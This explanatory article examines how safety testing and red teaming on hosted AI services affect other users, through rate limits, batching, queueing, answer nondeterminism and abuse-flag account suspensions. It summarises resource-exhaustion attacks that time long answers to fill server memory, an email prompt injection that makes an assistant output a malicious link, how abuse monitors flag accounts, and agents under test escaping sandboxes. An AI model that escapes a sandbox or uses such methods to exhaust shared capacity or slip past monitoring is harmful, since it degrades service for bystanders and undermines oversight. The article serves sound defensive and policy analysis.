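# How AI safety testing affects other users of shared AI services

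## What do the users of a hosted AI model share?

AI safety testing examines how an AI model can misbehave, and how easily, so that someone can fix the problem or at least warn others. Much of this work takes place on shared services. Most people who use a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, reach it over the internet through a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells or gives access to it. People who test a hosted model by attacking it often use the same machines, under the same rules, as other users, such as a dental practice drafting appointment reminders. A test can therefore affect people who have never heard of it.

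### The path of a request

Suppose a small travel agency has a chat assistant on its website, and a visitor asks how heavy a suitcase may be. The agency's software sends a request containing the question, some standing instructions and the conversation so far to the provider's endpoint, the network address that receives requests for a hosted model. The request includes a key that identifies the agency's account. The provider measures usage in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. Models read and write in tokens, and providers bill by them.

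Early on, the request meets a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. In November 2026, the lowest standard tier in *Rate limits*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, allowed an organization 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2. An account is limited by whichever cap it reaches first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives the example of an account allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, which would reach its limit after 20 tiny requests even though it had used few of its tokens. A provider may also apply a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, in which case a short burst fails even if the minute's total is modest. A request over the limit returns an error, and the agency's software has to wait and try again.

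The request must also get past the safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before the model starts answering or partway through the answer, and the reply usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. The customer can arrange a fallback, in which the provider sends the flagged request to another model, typically a less capable one. A refused request still counts against the rate limit. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work and beneficial life-science work can trigger the classifiers. A false positive is a harmless request or account that a provider treats as harmful.

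Providers also watch for patterns over time. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers over prompts and answers and passes the results to a separate system that looks for recurring misuse. Such monitoring can place an abuse flag on a request or an account, marking it as suspected of breaking the rules. Sometimes the only effect users see is a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra automated check can delay a response, and that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

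After passing all of this, the baggage question waits in a queue for a place on the hardware. A server usually processes requests in batches, or groups, that often come from different customers. Batching saves work because the chip has to read the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the trained model, from its memory at every step of producing text. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes how the chip reads them once per step for the whole batch, so forty customers with requests in the same batch share each reading.

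*CoRun* (2026), a paper on serving language models, describes the two stages that each request then goes through. In prefill, the server processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, stores intermediate results for reuse and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it adds one token per step until the answer is complete. Requests join and leave the batch between steps, so the question about suitcases may start out next to one user's forty-page contract and finish next to another user's poem. Requests place very uneven demands on the machine, because prefill for a long document can involve thousands of tokens, while a request in decode adds only one per step.

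The answer returns by the same route as the question, passing through any classifier that checks outputs, and the provider charges the agency's account for the tokens. Providers order these stages differently, and some checks run while the model is still producing the answer. The visitor sees only a sentence about suitcases, perhaps after waiting a second or two.

### Where users depend on one another

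Along that path, the agency relied on several things that other people were also using, most obviously computing capacity. Google Cloud customers who pay as they go for Gemini models get a baseline rate of tokens per minute and can exceed it when there is room. A "resource exhausted" error means that too many requests are competing for the same resource at that moment, not that the customer has hit a fixed quota. One reason OpenAI gives for its rate limits is that a customer sending too many requests "could bog down the API for everyone else". (The API is the interface through which software reaches the model.) A test that sends thousands of long prompts in a busy hour could likewise make unrelated customers wait longer. So could other heavy uses, such as a publisher translating its entire back catalogue.

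Fewer people share an account, but they depend on one another more closely. An organization account is a provider account that several people, projects or products use together, and providers apply most of their limits to it. OpenAI sets rate limits for organizations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. Some models also share an allowance (Anthropic counts traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 together), so a test of one model can use up what a colleague needed for another. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, an entire organization can temporarily lose access to certain models if suspicious activity exceeds a threshold and the organization has not given each of its users a separate identifier. One team's test could therefore cut off another team's product and all of its customers, who in the travel agency's case are all the visitors to its website.

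Users also share safety filters and access rules. Some providers give vetted customers looser filters, and OpenAI has a special access program for life sciences work, but ordinary customers of a model generally face the same filters and rules. A successful test can harm other users by leading to changes in these controls. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. If a tester reports one and the provider tightens a classifier in response, harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak could start to fail for everyone. Access rules determine who may use a model, and one test report has led to the withdrawal of a model from all its customers.

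Finally, many newer uses of AI involve outside services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. Agents that write software fetch code and models from public repositories, the sites where developers store and publish them, and many other people use those sites too. Testers usually rely on sandboxing, which means restricting what a system can reach, for example by limiting its internet connection. If the sandbox has a gap, an agent under test could break into or damage a service that thousands of others use, and in 2026 tests did reach outside systems. The people affected need not be customers of any AI provider.

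### Who tests, and with how many requests

Providers do much of the testing themselves and also hire contractors. Microsoft has had a formal AI red team since 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models from several companies. Independent researchers at universities, nonprofits and security firms also test models, often through the same paid accounts as anyone else. Customers test their own products too. The travel agency, for example, may want to check whether a visitor can talk its assistant into promising a free flight. A provider can choose which machines its own team uses, but a researcher with an ordinary account has to use whichever ones serve the public endpoint.

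Their methods differ too, and the difference in volume of requests matters most to other users. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. In manual red teaming, a person writes a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to try next. This is slow, so a day's work may put less load on the servers than a single busy customer does in a minute. An automated evaluation is a scripted test that sends many prompts or tasks to a model and scores the results. The two overlap in practice. As Microsoft's product range grew, its red team found purely manual work impractical and built a tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues still distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which uses a fixed set of test questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, while red teaming takes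 far more human effort but can find kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers.

Automated tests grow large because they combine many prompts with many attacks and repeat each combination. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a typical jailbreak evaluation as a library of attacks applied to a collection of harmful prompts. One model generates or transforms the attacks, the model under test answers, and another model judges whether the attack worked. Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers have to repeat an attack to learn how often it works. A test with 200 harmful prompts, 20 attack techniques and 10 repetitions of each combination would send 200 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 requests to the model under test, plus calls to the other two models, which may also be on a hosted service.

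Suppose each of these requests has 500 tokens and each answer 300. The run needs 20 million input tokens and 12 million output tokens. Under the limits for Claude Fable 5.2 given above, the request limit alone would let the run finish in 10 minutes and the input limit in 40, but the output limit means it would take two hours. During that time, the test would use the organization's whole output allowance for that model, unless it first reached the tier's monthly spending cap of $500. Reaching the cap would be worse for colleagues, because the organization's requests then fail until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit.

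The number of prompts does not reliably predict the other kinds of harm, though. A careful tester who sends only twenty prompts adds no noticeable load to the hardware, but can still get a shared account flagged for abuse or find a jailbreak that leads the provider to rewrite its filters.

### Bystanders and external costs

A bystander here is a person or organization that is harmed or inconvenienced by a test without running it, ordering it or agreeing to it. Examples include the visitor who waits longer for an answer about suitcases and the volunteer who maintains a code repository that a runaway agent has damaged. A researcher who runs a test and has their own account suspended is not a bystander, even if the suspension is unfair. Colleagues who share an account are harder to classify. If the company ordered the test, it has agreed to it, but a product team that nobody consulted is affected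 much as a stranger would be.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an external cost. Helbling's *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of a polluter that considers its own expenses and profits but ignores the harm its smoke does to the neighbors. The polluter therefore produces more smoke than it would if it had to pay the total cost to society, which is the private cost plus the external cost. Similarly, testers pay for their tokens and their time but not for the delays they cause other users, so they have little reason to move a large run from Tuesday afternoon to Sunday night.

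Many of the costs of testing are not external in this sense. A tester's bill is a private cost, and it can include refused requests, because Anthropic charges for refusals in certain categories even when the model has produced no output. Providers pay for their own red teams and the machines those teams use. They may recover the money through their prices, so all customers contribute a little, but customers also pay for a provider's electricity this way and are not usually considered bystanders to it.

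External effects can also be good. Helbling's example is research and development, which adds to what everybody knows while the company that paid for it collects only part of the return. Safety testing is similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a scammer who sends an email with a hidden instruction telling the recipient's email-summarizing assistant to output a malicious link. If a tester finds that weakness first and the provider fixes it, everyone who uses the assistant is safer, including people whose service was a little slower during the test. These users never learn of the fix and pay the tester nothing. Microsoft's team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive, since it does not believe anyone can rule them out.

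Testers who ignore the delay and disruption they cause will be careless about how they test. But because most of the benefit goes to other people, there will also tend to be too little testing overall. A rule that simply discouraged testing would help with the first problem and make the second worse. A test should be judged by how much protection it provides, how much it delays or disrupts other users, and whether the tester could have had the same result with less disruption.

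Users affected by someone else's safety testing are badly placed to resolve the problem themselves. Private bargaining can sometimes reduce harm to third parties, as when a landlord pays a factory to emit less smoke, but the parties must know who is affecting whom and be able to reach a deal without much trouble. A customer whose answer arrives three seconds late has no idea who else was in the batch. The provider knows or could find out, and it also sets the rate limits and filters. Most of the decisions therefore fall to the provider, whose interests only partly match those of its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create.

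## Can heavy testing slow down a model or change its answers for other users?

Heavy testing can do both, though on a large service the effect is probably too small for most users to notice. On a small server, a heavy test can make everyone else wait many times longer. On a big provider's service, a test is most likely to harm the tester's own colleagues, whose product shares the same account limits. Other users' answers can also change slightly because of the way computers round numbers.

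### Why one long answer outweighs many short ones

Requests join and leave a batch between steps, which is called continuous batching. Under the older static batching, a batch ended only when its longest answer was complete, so a short answer could have to wait for a long one. With continuous batching, a short answer leaves as soon as it is done, and a waiting request takes its place.

A long answer therefore no longer delays other requests directly, but it does take up memory. The server stores intermediate results during prefill, the reading phase, and adds to them with every token it writes during decode, the writing phase. This store, the key-value cache, normally stays in the chip's memory until the request is finished. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, ran Llama-2-7b, a small open model, on a single graphics processor (GPU) with room for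 10,000 tokens of cache. If every request has a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer, about 19 of them fit at full length. A single request with a 500-token prompt and a 3,000-token answer would eventually take up more than a third of the space.

It would also hold that space for longer. A rough measure of the burden is the average number of tokens a request keeps in memory multiplied by the number of steps it stays there. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer holds an average of 650 tokens for 300 steps, for a total of 195,000. With a 3,000-token answer, it holds an average of 2,000 tokens for 3,000 steps, for a total of 6 million. An answer ten times as long therefore creates about 31 times the burden, even though each counts as one request.

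Slowdowns start when the server's memory fills up. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, under its default settings. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, everything behind it waits too, including small requests that would have fit. If the requests already running outgrow the memory, the server evicts one of them, and that user's answer stops partway through. The server later has to reprocess the prompt and everything written so far before it can continue.

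A milder slowdown occurs before that point. At each decoding step, the chip reads the stored results of all running requests, and Wang and colleagues found that the time per step rises roughly linearly with the total amount of these results. One customer's long documents therefore make everyone's text appear a little more slowly.

### What a test does to the queue

Waiting times grow faster than traffic. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is utilization, the share of capacity in use. If a test raises utilization from 70% to 90%, this value rises from 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, to 0.90/0.10, or 9. Traffic has risen by less than a third, but the average wait is almost four times as long.

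If the same test runs on a pool of machines 100 times larger, also at 70% utilization, it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Utilization rises to 70.2%, the formula gives 0.702/0.298, or 2.36, and waits grow by about 1%. The effect also depends on how full the pool was before the test. If the large pool had been running at 98%, the same addition would have lengthened waits by about 11%.

The one-server formula is a simplification. A model server handles many requests at once, its speed depends on what they contain, and a provider can add machines or turn requests away. A large pool of servers with a common queue also has shorter waits at a given utilization than the formula gives. But the curve has the same general shape in real services, nearly flat while there is spare capacity and very steep when there is almost none.

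The slowdown also depends on which machines share the test's load. A provider with an enormous number of chips may still serve an old or specialized model from a handful of them, so the load from testing that model would fall on a small group of users. Routing can concentrate the load further. Some services spread a customer's requests across replicas, which are running copies of the model, while others send them all to the same replica. If they all go to one replica, a test could slow that replica's users while the other replicas have spare capacity.

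### How big is a big test?

The earlier example of a jailbreak evaluation had 40,000 requests with answers of 300 tokens each, or 12 million output tokens. Models that reason at length before answering can write far more. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the average output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, on several benchmarks. The model wrote 240 tokens per question on grade-school mathematics, 3,267 on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 5,980 per task in a computer terminal. If answers averaged 3,267 tokens, the 40,000 requests would produce about 131 million output tokens, eleven times the earlier estimate.

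A very large test might combine 1,000 harmful prompts with 50 attack techniques and run each combination 10 times, which makes 500,000 requests. With 500-token prompts and 3,267-token answers, it would use 250 million input tokens and about 1.63 billion output tokens, or about 1.9 billion in all. This estimate is probably a little high, since many jailbreak attempts end in a short refusal.

At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said its API handled more than 6 billion tokens a minute. The whole test would equal about 19 seconds of that traffic. Spread over a day, it would add 1.3 million tokens a minute, or roughly 0.02%. The comparison is crude because the OpenAI figure is more than a year old and covers all the models on its API, while a test may use only one, and because output tokens take more computation than input tokens. But even a share ten times larger would be 0.2%,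 too little to matter unless the servers were already near capacity.

Under the lowest-tier limits for Claude Fable 5.2, an ordinary account would need more than eleven days to send this test, even without the monthly spending cap.

Ordinary demand can overwhelm a provider. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as an example. According to the paper, the service suffered disruptions because huge numbers of people tried the model and its long chains of reasoning took more computing than expected. Neither cause involves safety testing. The paper's source is a post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so the details deserve some caution.

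### What the experiments measured

The best measurements of how one user can slow down others come from security research on resource exhaustion attacks, which try to make a model waste as much capacity as possible. Safety tests have a different aim, so these experiments are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. They are still useful because a careless test with very long answers loads the server in some of the same ways.

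Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one GPU and mixed normal requests with requests from an existing attack that provokes extremely long answers. Even when between half and three quarters of the requests were hostile, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token, and the time between tokens rose by about 7%. Earlier papers had reported slowdowns of seven to ten times, but Wang and colleagues argue that with continuous batching, most of the slowdown falls on the attacker's own requests. A long-running request takes one place in the batch while the other places keep opening up for new requests. They estimate that with at least 16 places and a prompt that takes a tenth of a second to read, each hostile request adds at most about 6 milliseconds to a normal user's expected wait.

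That holds only while the server has spare memory. In the paper's main comparison, the same attack pushed the server past its memory limit. The server evicted requests 1,104 times, and the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds. Wang and colleagues then tried a new method that times its requests to keep the memory nearly full. This raised the average wait to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B, another open model. The wait on Gemma3-12B was 742 times the normal figure.

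The number of requests was a very poor predictor of how long other users waited. On Qwen3-8B, one older attack sent 4,613 requests without lengthening the wait for a first token, while the new method raised it to 11 seconds with 180. Timing also mattered a great deal. When the researchers kept the very long answers but stopped adjusting to the state of the server, the average wait was 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the full method in the same set of runs. A clumsy safety test on a small server is probably more like the version without those adjustments, although it would have to produce many very long answers to cause a similar delay.

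The attack cost about 40% less in busy hours, when normal traffic had already used up much of the memory. On two of the three models, waits for the first token grew by a larger factor when normal users were sending short instructions than when they were having long conversations. Spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two cut the waits considerably, and with eight the attack no longer worked.

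The researchers ran all of this on their own eight-GPU server, with no limit on how much memory one customer could occupy. They also studied a commercial deployment with an industry partner, but only by passively observing two replicas, since an attack might have disrupted a live service. They say that strict quotas, fair queuing and hard caps on answer length would each weaken the method. The figure of 742 is therefore evidence about a small, unprotected server and does not predict the result on a service like ChatGPT.

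Miao and colleagues tested a gentler mix on a single isolated GPU. They sent 20 requests a minute, 10% of them hostile, and waits for the first token became two to three times as long. The added delay was tiny in absolute terms. In a related simulation with 200 normal accounts, the wait rose from 22 milliseconds to 40, which no person would notice, and text output slowed from 79 tokens a second to 60. The load on the server grew much more, from an average of 2.2 requests running at a time to 17.4, so a server with less spare capacity would have been overloaded.

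They also tried some common protections in that simulation. Limiting each user to 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute made no real difference, because the hostile requests arrived no more often than normal ones. Capping every answer at 8,192 tokens reduced the wait to 30 milliseconds, though such a cap can cut off a legitimate long answer. The team also sent its prompts to commercial services, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The answers got longer and slower, but the team didn't measure whether any other customer had to wait.

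### Fair scheduling

Much of the harm in these experiments depends on a queue that serves requests strictly in order of arrival. Under that rule, if one person sends a thousand requests at noon, everyone who arrives a minute later has to wait behind them. The usual remedy is to limit requests per minute, but Sheng and colleagues point out that such limits restrict a customer even when the machines are idle, and that they count a 200-token request the same as a 2,000-token one.

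Their alternative, the virtual token counter, keeps a running score for each customer. Each input token adds 1 to the score and each output token adds 2, weights that the researchers took from OpenAI's prices at the time. When the batch has room, the server takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest score. A tester's request with 500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens would add 6,500 to the tester's score. A website visitor's question with 400 input tokens and a 60-token answer would add 520 to the website's score. If both customers have requests waiting, the server would therefore process about twelve of the website's questions for each of the tester's requests. If the website has nothing waiting, the tester can use the whole machine.

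Without a correction, a customer who sent no requests all night would return in the morning with a very low score and could then crowd out everybody else. The server therefore raises a returning customer's score to the lowest score among those already waiting, so that nobody can save up unused time.

Sheng and colleagues prove that if two customers both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most 2 × max(wᵢL, wₒM). Here wᵢ and wₒ are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest allowed prompt, and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. On their 10,000-token server, this limit is 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the two customers compete. More importantly for bystanders, they also prove a limit on how long a customer with nothing waiting or running can wait for its next request to start. This limit depends on how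 many customers are active, not on how many requests the others send.

In one experiment, a customer sent a steady 30 requests a minute while another kept increasing its traffic until it was using well over half of the server's capacity. The steady customer's response time stayed about the same. The researchers also replayed ten minutes of traffic from 27 simulated customers, based on logs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The table gives the largest gap in service between customers, by the paper's measure, and the total tokens processed per second.

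| Scheduling rule | Largest gap in service | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 760 | 777 |
| Virtual token counter | 368 | 779 |
| Cap of 5 requests a minute | 144 | 340 |
| Cap of 20 requests a minute | 447 | 694 |
| Cap of 30 requests a minute | 694 | 747 |

The counter cut the largest gap by about half with no loss of speed. A cap of five requests a minute produced a smaller gap, but only by leaving more than half of the server's capacity unused. A cap of 30 requests a minute wasted little capacity but protected hardly anyone.

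This was a small model on one GPU, and this kind of fairness has limits on any hardware. The server does not interrupt a running request, so a very long answer holds its memory until it finishes. According to Wang and colleagues, fair queuing would remove most of the blocking at the head of the queue, but memory already in use would still slow everyone's text, and a very aggressive version could keep people who legitimately work with long documents from being served. The counter also treats each account as a separate customer, so a tester with ten accounts would get ten shares. Sheng and colleagues also describe a weighted version, which would let a provider give tests a smaller share without moving them to low-priority or reserved capacity.

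### The tester's own colleagues

A test far too small to strain the provider's machines can still use up its own organization's entire usage allowance. Tests seem much more likely to disrupt someone's service this way than by overloading the provider. This inference is based on the published limits, not on a count of incidents, but using up an allowance requires no unusual conditions.

The lowest standard tier for Claude Fable 5.2 allows 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If the answers in a test average 3,267 tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did on Humanity's Last Exam, 31 requests a minute use the entire output allowance. A developer who watched only requests would see less than 1% of the request limit in use and might reasonably think there was plenty left.

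Suppose the developer works for the travel agency with the chat assistant. On a busy afternoon the assistant gives perhaps 50 answers a minute of 60 tokens each, so it needs 3,000 output tokens a minute, or 3% of the allowance. Its requests may still fail, because a single shared limit doesn't reserve that 3% and the test competes for the same capacity. The test has an advantage because a typical script retries automatically for hours, while a website tries once or twice and then shows the visitor an error message. If 95% of the attempts come from the test, it will get most of the capacity.

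Fair scheduling on the provider's side would not help the agency. The rate limit rejects requests before they reach the queue, and even if they got through, a scheduler that tracks usage by account would treat the test and the website as one customer. The provider would have no reason to suspect a problem, because its machines are running normally and the agency is getting the service it pays for. The visitors asking about suitcases have no part in the test and cannot tell it from an outage.

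The organization can mostly fix this itself. On OpenAI's service, for example, the agency could put the test in its own project and cap that project well below the total limit. The developer could also send fewer queries or run the test at night. The organization also needs to watch its monthly spending cap.

### Do other users get different answers?

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get differently worded answers. Developers can turn this off by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then always takes the token with the highest probability, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

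In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that other people's traffic was the main reason the same prompt can get different answers. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme case. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

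Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model's answers to the same prompt vary primarily because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). Many engineers had blamed parallel parts of the chip for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which the lab said was rarely the problem. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes because that is faster. When more requests arrive from other users, the batch grows, the software adds the numbers in a different order, and the last digits of the results change. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

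The effect is easy to produce. The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The model was Qwen3-235B, and the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to Suiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

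A heavy test can change another user's answer, but so can any other traffic, including a publisher's bulk translation or ordinary weekday use. Only the size of the batch matters, not its contents, so nothing from the test's prompts enters the other user's conversation this way. There is no particular reason to expect the changed answer to be worse. Most people could never notice the change, because the products they use already run with some randomness switched on.

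Users who need exact repetition do have a problem. They include companies that check whether a software update has changed their assistant's replies, and safety testers. A borderline jailbreak might succeed on a quiet server and fail on a busy one with the same prompt and settings, which is another reason to repeat each attempt.

Suiche calls this a fundamental trade-off between identical results and speed and doubts that anyone can simply patch it, which seems too pessimistic. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a fully deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used serving program, that also works with several common time-saving techniques. People who run their own servers can therefore choose repeatable answers if they accept some loss of speed, but customers of a hosted model are limited to what the provider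 offers.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In some designs, each expert accepts at most a fixed number of tokens per batch, and any excess tokens skip the expert or go to a different one. Tokens from different customers then compete for places, so the contents of one person's request, not just its presence, could affect another person's answer. If the serving software never turns tokens away, this competition can affect only speed, for example when many similar tokens go to the same few experts and the chips that hold the others sit idle.

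It is unclear how much of this happens in commercial services. Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource-exhaustion research has one sentence on the subject, about a 2025 attack called RepetitionCurse that exploits uneven routing among experts. The 1,000-answer experiment is slight evidence against such effects, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model and its answers matched perfectly once the rounding problem was fixed. But all the requests were identical, so the experiment did not test how a batch full of attack prompts would affect another user's request.

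## Who else is affected when a test is flagged as abuse?

People who share an account with the tester are most at risk. A provider that mistakes a test for an attack can also cut off the tester's colleagues and the customers of any product that runs on the same account. It is hard to say how often this happens. Testers have lost their own accounts, and whole companies have lost access by mistake, but nobody has shown that a safety test caused any of the well-documented company-wide cases.

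### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Abuse monitoring on Microsoft's Azure service begins with classifiers that sort harmful content into categories and rate its severity. Microsoft lists the frequency and severity of such content among the signs of recurring misuse, so fifty harmful prompts in an hour are stronger evidence of misuse than one. Authorized employees may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the automatic judgment, unless the customer is approved for modified abuse monitoring. Once abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action.

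For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI has a similar procedure aimed mainly at dangerous biology and chemistry. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model.

The rules for hacking-related requests are different. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily withdraw access to its most capable models while it reviews suspicious activity. The restriction lasts seven days, and a customer who wants access back sooner has to contact support. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will keep none of their data, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

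Beyond these special checks, OpenAI can warn any account holder, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. The holder can ask for a review at each stage but isn't guaranteed to get the account back. Anthropic also sends warnings and hears appeals. It bases warnings to API customers on violations across the entire account, so one person's prompts can lead to a warning for everyone on it. Providers don't always follow these steps in order and can ban an account after a first offense.

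### Why a test looks like an attack

A useful jailbreak test has to use the kind of prompt an attacker would send. The classifier's only input is the text, which may be identical whether it comes from a tester or an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends adversarial test cases before a product launches and suggests Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates them. But OpenAI's account rules list attempts to bypass safety filters as a reason for a warning, so a developer who followed the guide with an ordinary account could plausibly receive one.

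Large scripted tests can also look like attempts to copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is a normal technique when the developer has permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, about the size of a modest red-team run. A provider therefore can't tell a copier's account from a tester's by volume alone and has to look at other signs, such as whether many accounts send similar prompts or share payment details. A research group that spread a test over several accounts would look more suspicious as a result.

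### Who loses access along with the tester

The number of bystanders depends mostly on what the provider blocks.

| What the provider blocks | Who may lose service besides the tester |
|---|---|
| One request | Usually nobody |
| One end user | Anyone who shares that user's identifier |
| One project | Colleagues and customers who depend on the project |
| The organization account | Every team, product and customer on the account |
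| A reseller's account | Potentially all of the reseller's customers |

Running a test in a separate project keeps it from using up a product's rate limit, but may not protect the product from being blocked for abuse. OpenAI's documentation on these checks describes action against a single user or a whole organization and doesn't mention blocking just one project. However, OpenAI can approve one project for its vetted cybersecurity program without approving the rest of the organization.

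Users whose own accounts are in good standing can lose access when Anthropic puts their organization on hold. Anthropic's help page has instructions for these users. They can see which organization is on hold when they log in, and can request a review.

A reseller such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through a single account, adds another company to the chain. If one of its customers doesn't label individual users, all of that customer's requests reach the provider under one identity. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that a block triggered by one person "can affect your whole account". If the travel agency were such a customer, one visitor trying out jailbreaks could get the chat assistant blocked for every other visitor. A provider could in principle also cut off the reseller, which would affect the reseller's other customers.

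OpenRouter also forbids red teaming without its approval. Its *Red Teaming* lists bans by providers and a ban from the whole platform among the possible consequences. Applicants have to name the models, techniques and expected timeline, and approval generally takes five business days. OpenRouter can then coordinate with the providers so they do not flag the account.

### Identifiers for individual users

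Customers can reduce the number of bystanders affected by telling the provider which requests come from the same person. On OpenAI's service, they can send a safety identifier, a string of characters that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* recommends hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID instead. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes these identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

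After human review and warnings, OpenAI can use these labels to restrict one suspicious user of a cybersecurity model without restricting the rest of the organization.

Identifiers are optional, though, and easy to get wrong. Suppose the travel agency's developer puts the same identifier on every request because the software accepts it and the website works. The provider then sees thousands of visitors as one user. If a test leads OpenAI to block that identifier, the assistant stops working for all of them. For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so the block could last longer than a temporary suspension of the organization.

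Good labels don't fully protect other users either. A blocked user might open a new account with the agency, and OpenAI expects its customers to prevent this. OpenAI can still cut off the whole organization after repeated violations. Customers also have to supply identifiers separately for OpenAI's real-time voice interface, which a developer could easily forget to do.

### How three flags can stop an account

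Suppose an account sends 1,000 harmless requests in a week, the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and three flags trigger action against the whole account. These numbers are invented because OpenAI mentions thresholds in its documentation without giving their values.

On average the account collects one false flag. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of three or more is about 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½), or 8%, where the terms in brackets stand for no flags, one flag and two flags. About eight in every hundred such accounts would face action that week although nobody had done anything wrong.

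Now a colleague on the same account runs a red-team test with 500 prompts. Even if the classifier flags only 2% of them, the test adds ten flags on average, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 8% to 99.9%. If it flags half, the account will almost certainly cross the threshold within the first dozen prompts, and the website may go down before the colleague sees any results.

A real provider would probably not use such a crude rule, because it would penalize customers for sending many requests. An account with 10,000 harmless requests would collect ten false flags on average and would nearly always face action. The provider could instead act when it flags more than 1% of an account's requests. Our account with 1,000 harmless requests would then have only about one chance in nine million of reaching ten false flags. But this threshold would do very little to protect customers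 from a colleague's test. If the classifier catches half of the colleague's prompts, it flags 250 of the account's 1,500 requests, or about 17%, and everyone still loses access.

Identifiers do help with that. Suppose the 1,000 harmless requests come from 100 visitors who send ten each, and the original three-flag rule applies to each visitor separately. The colleague still crosses the threshold, but the chance that any of those 100 visitors collects three false flags is about 1 in 84,000.

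The weakest assumption is that false positives are independent. They tend to cluster, because a company that writes about pesticides all day will trigger a chemistry classifier more often than a travel agency will. Suppose one account in ten has 1% of its requests wrongly flagged and the others have none. The average is still 0.1%, but nearly all the customers wrongly caught by the three-flag rule would be the same ones week after week.

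### Documented suspensions

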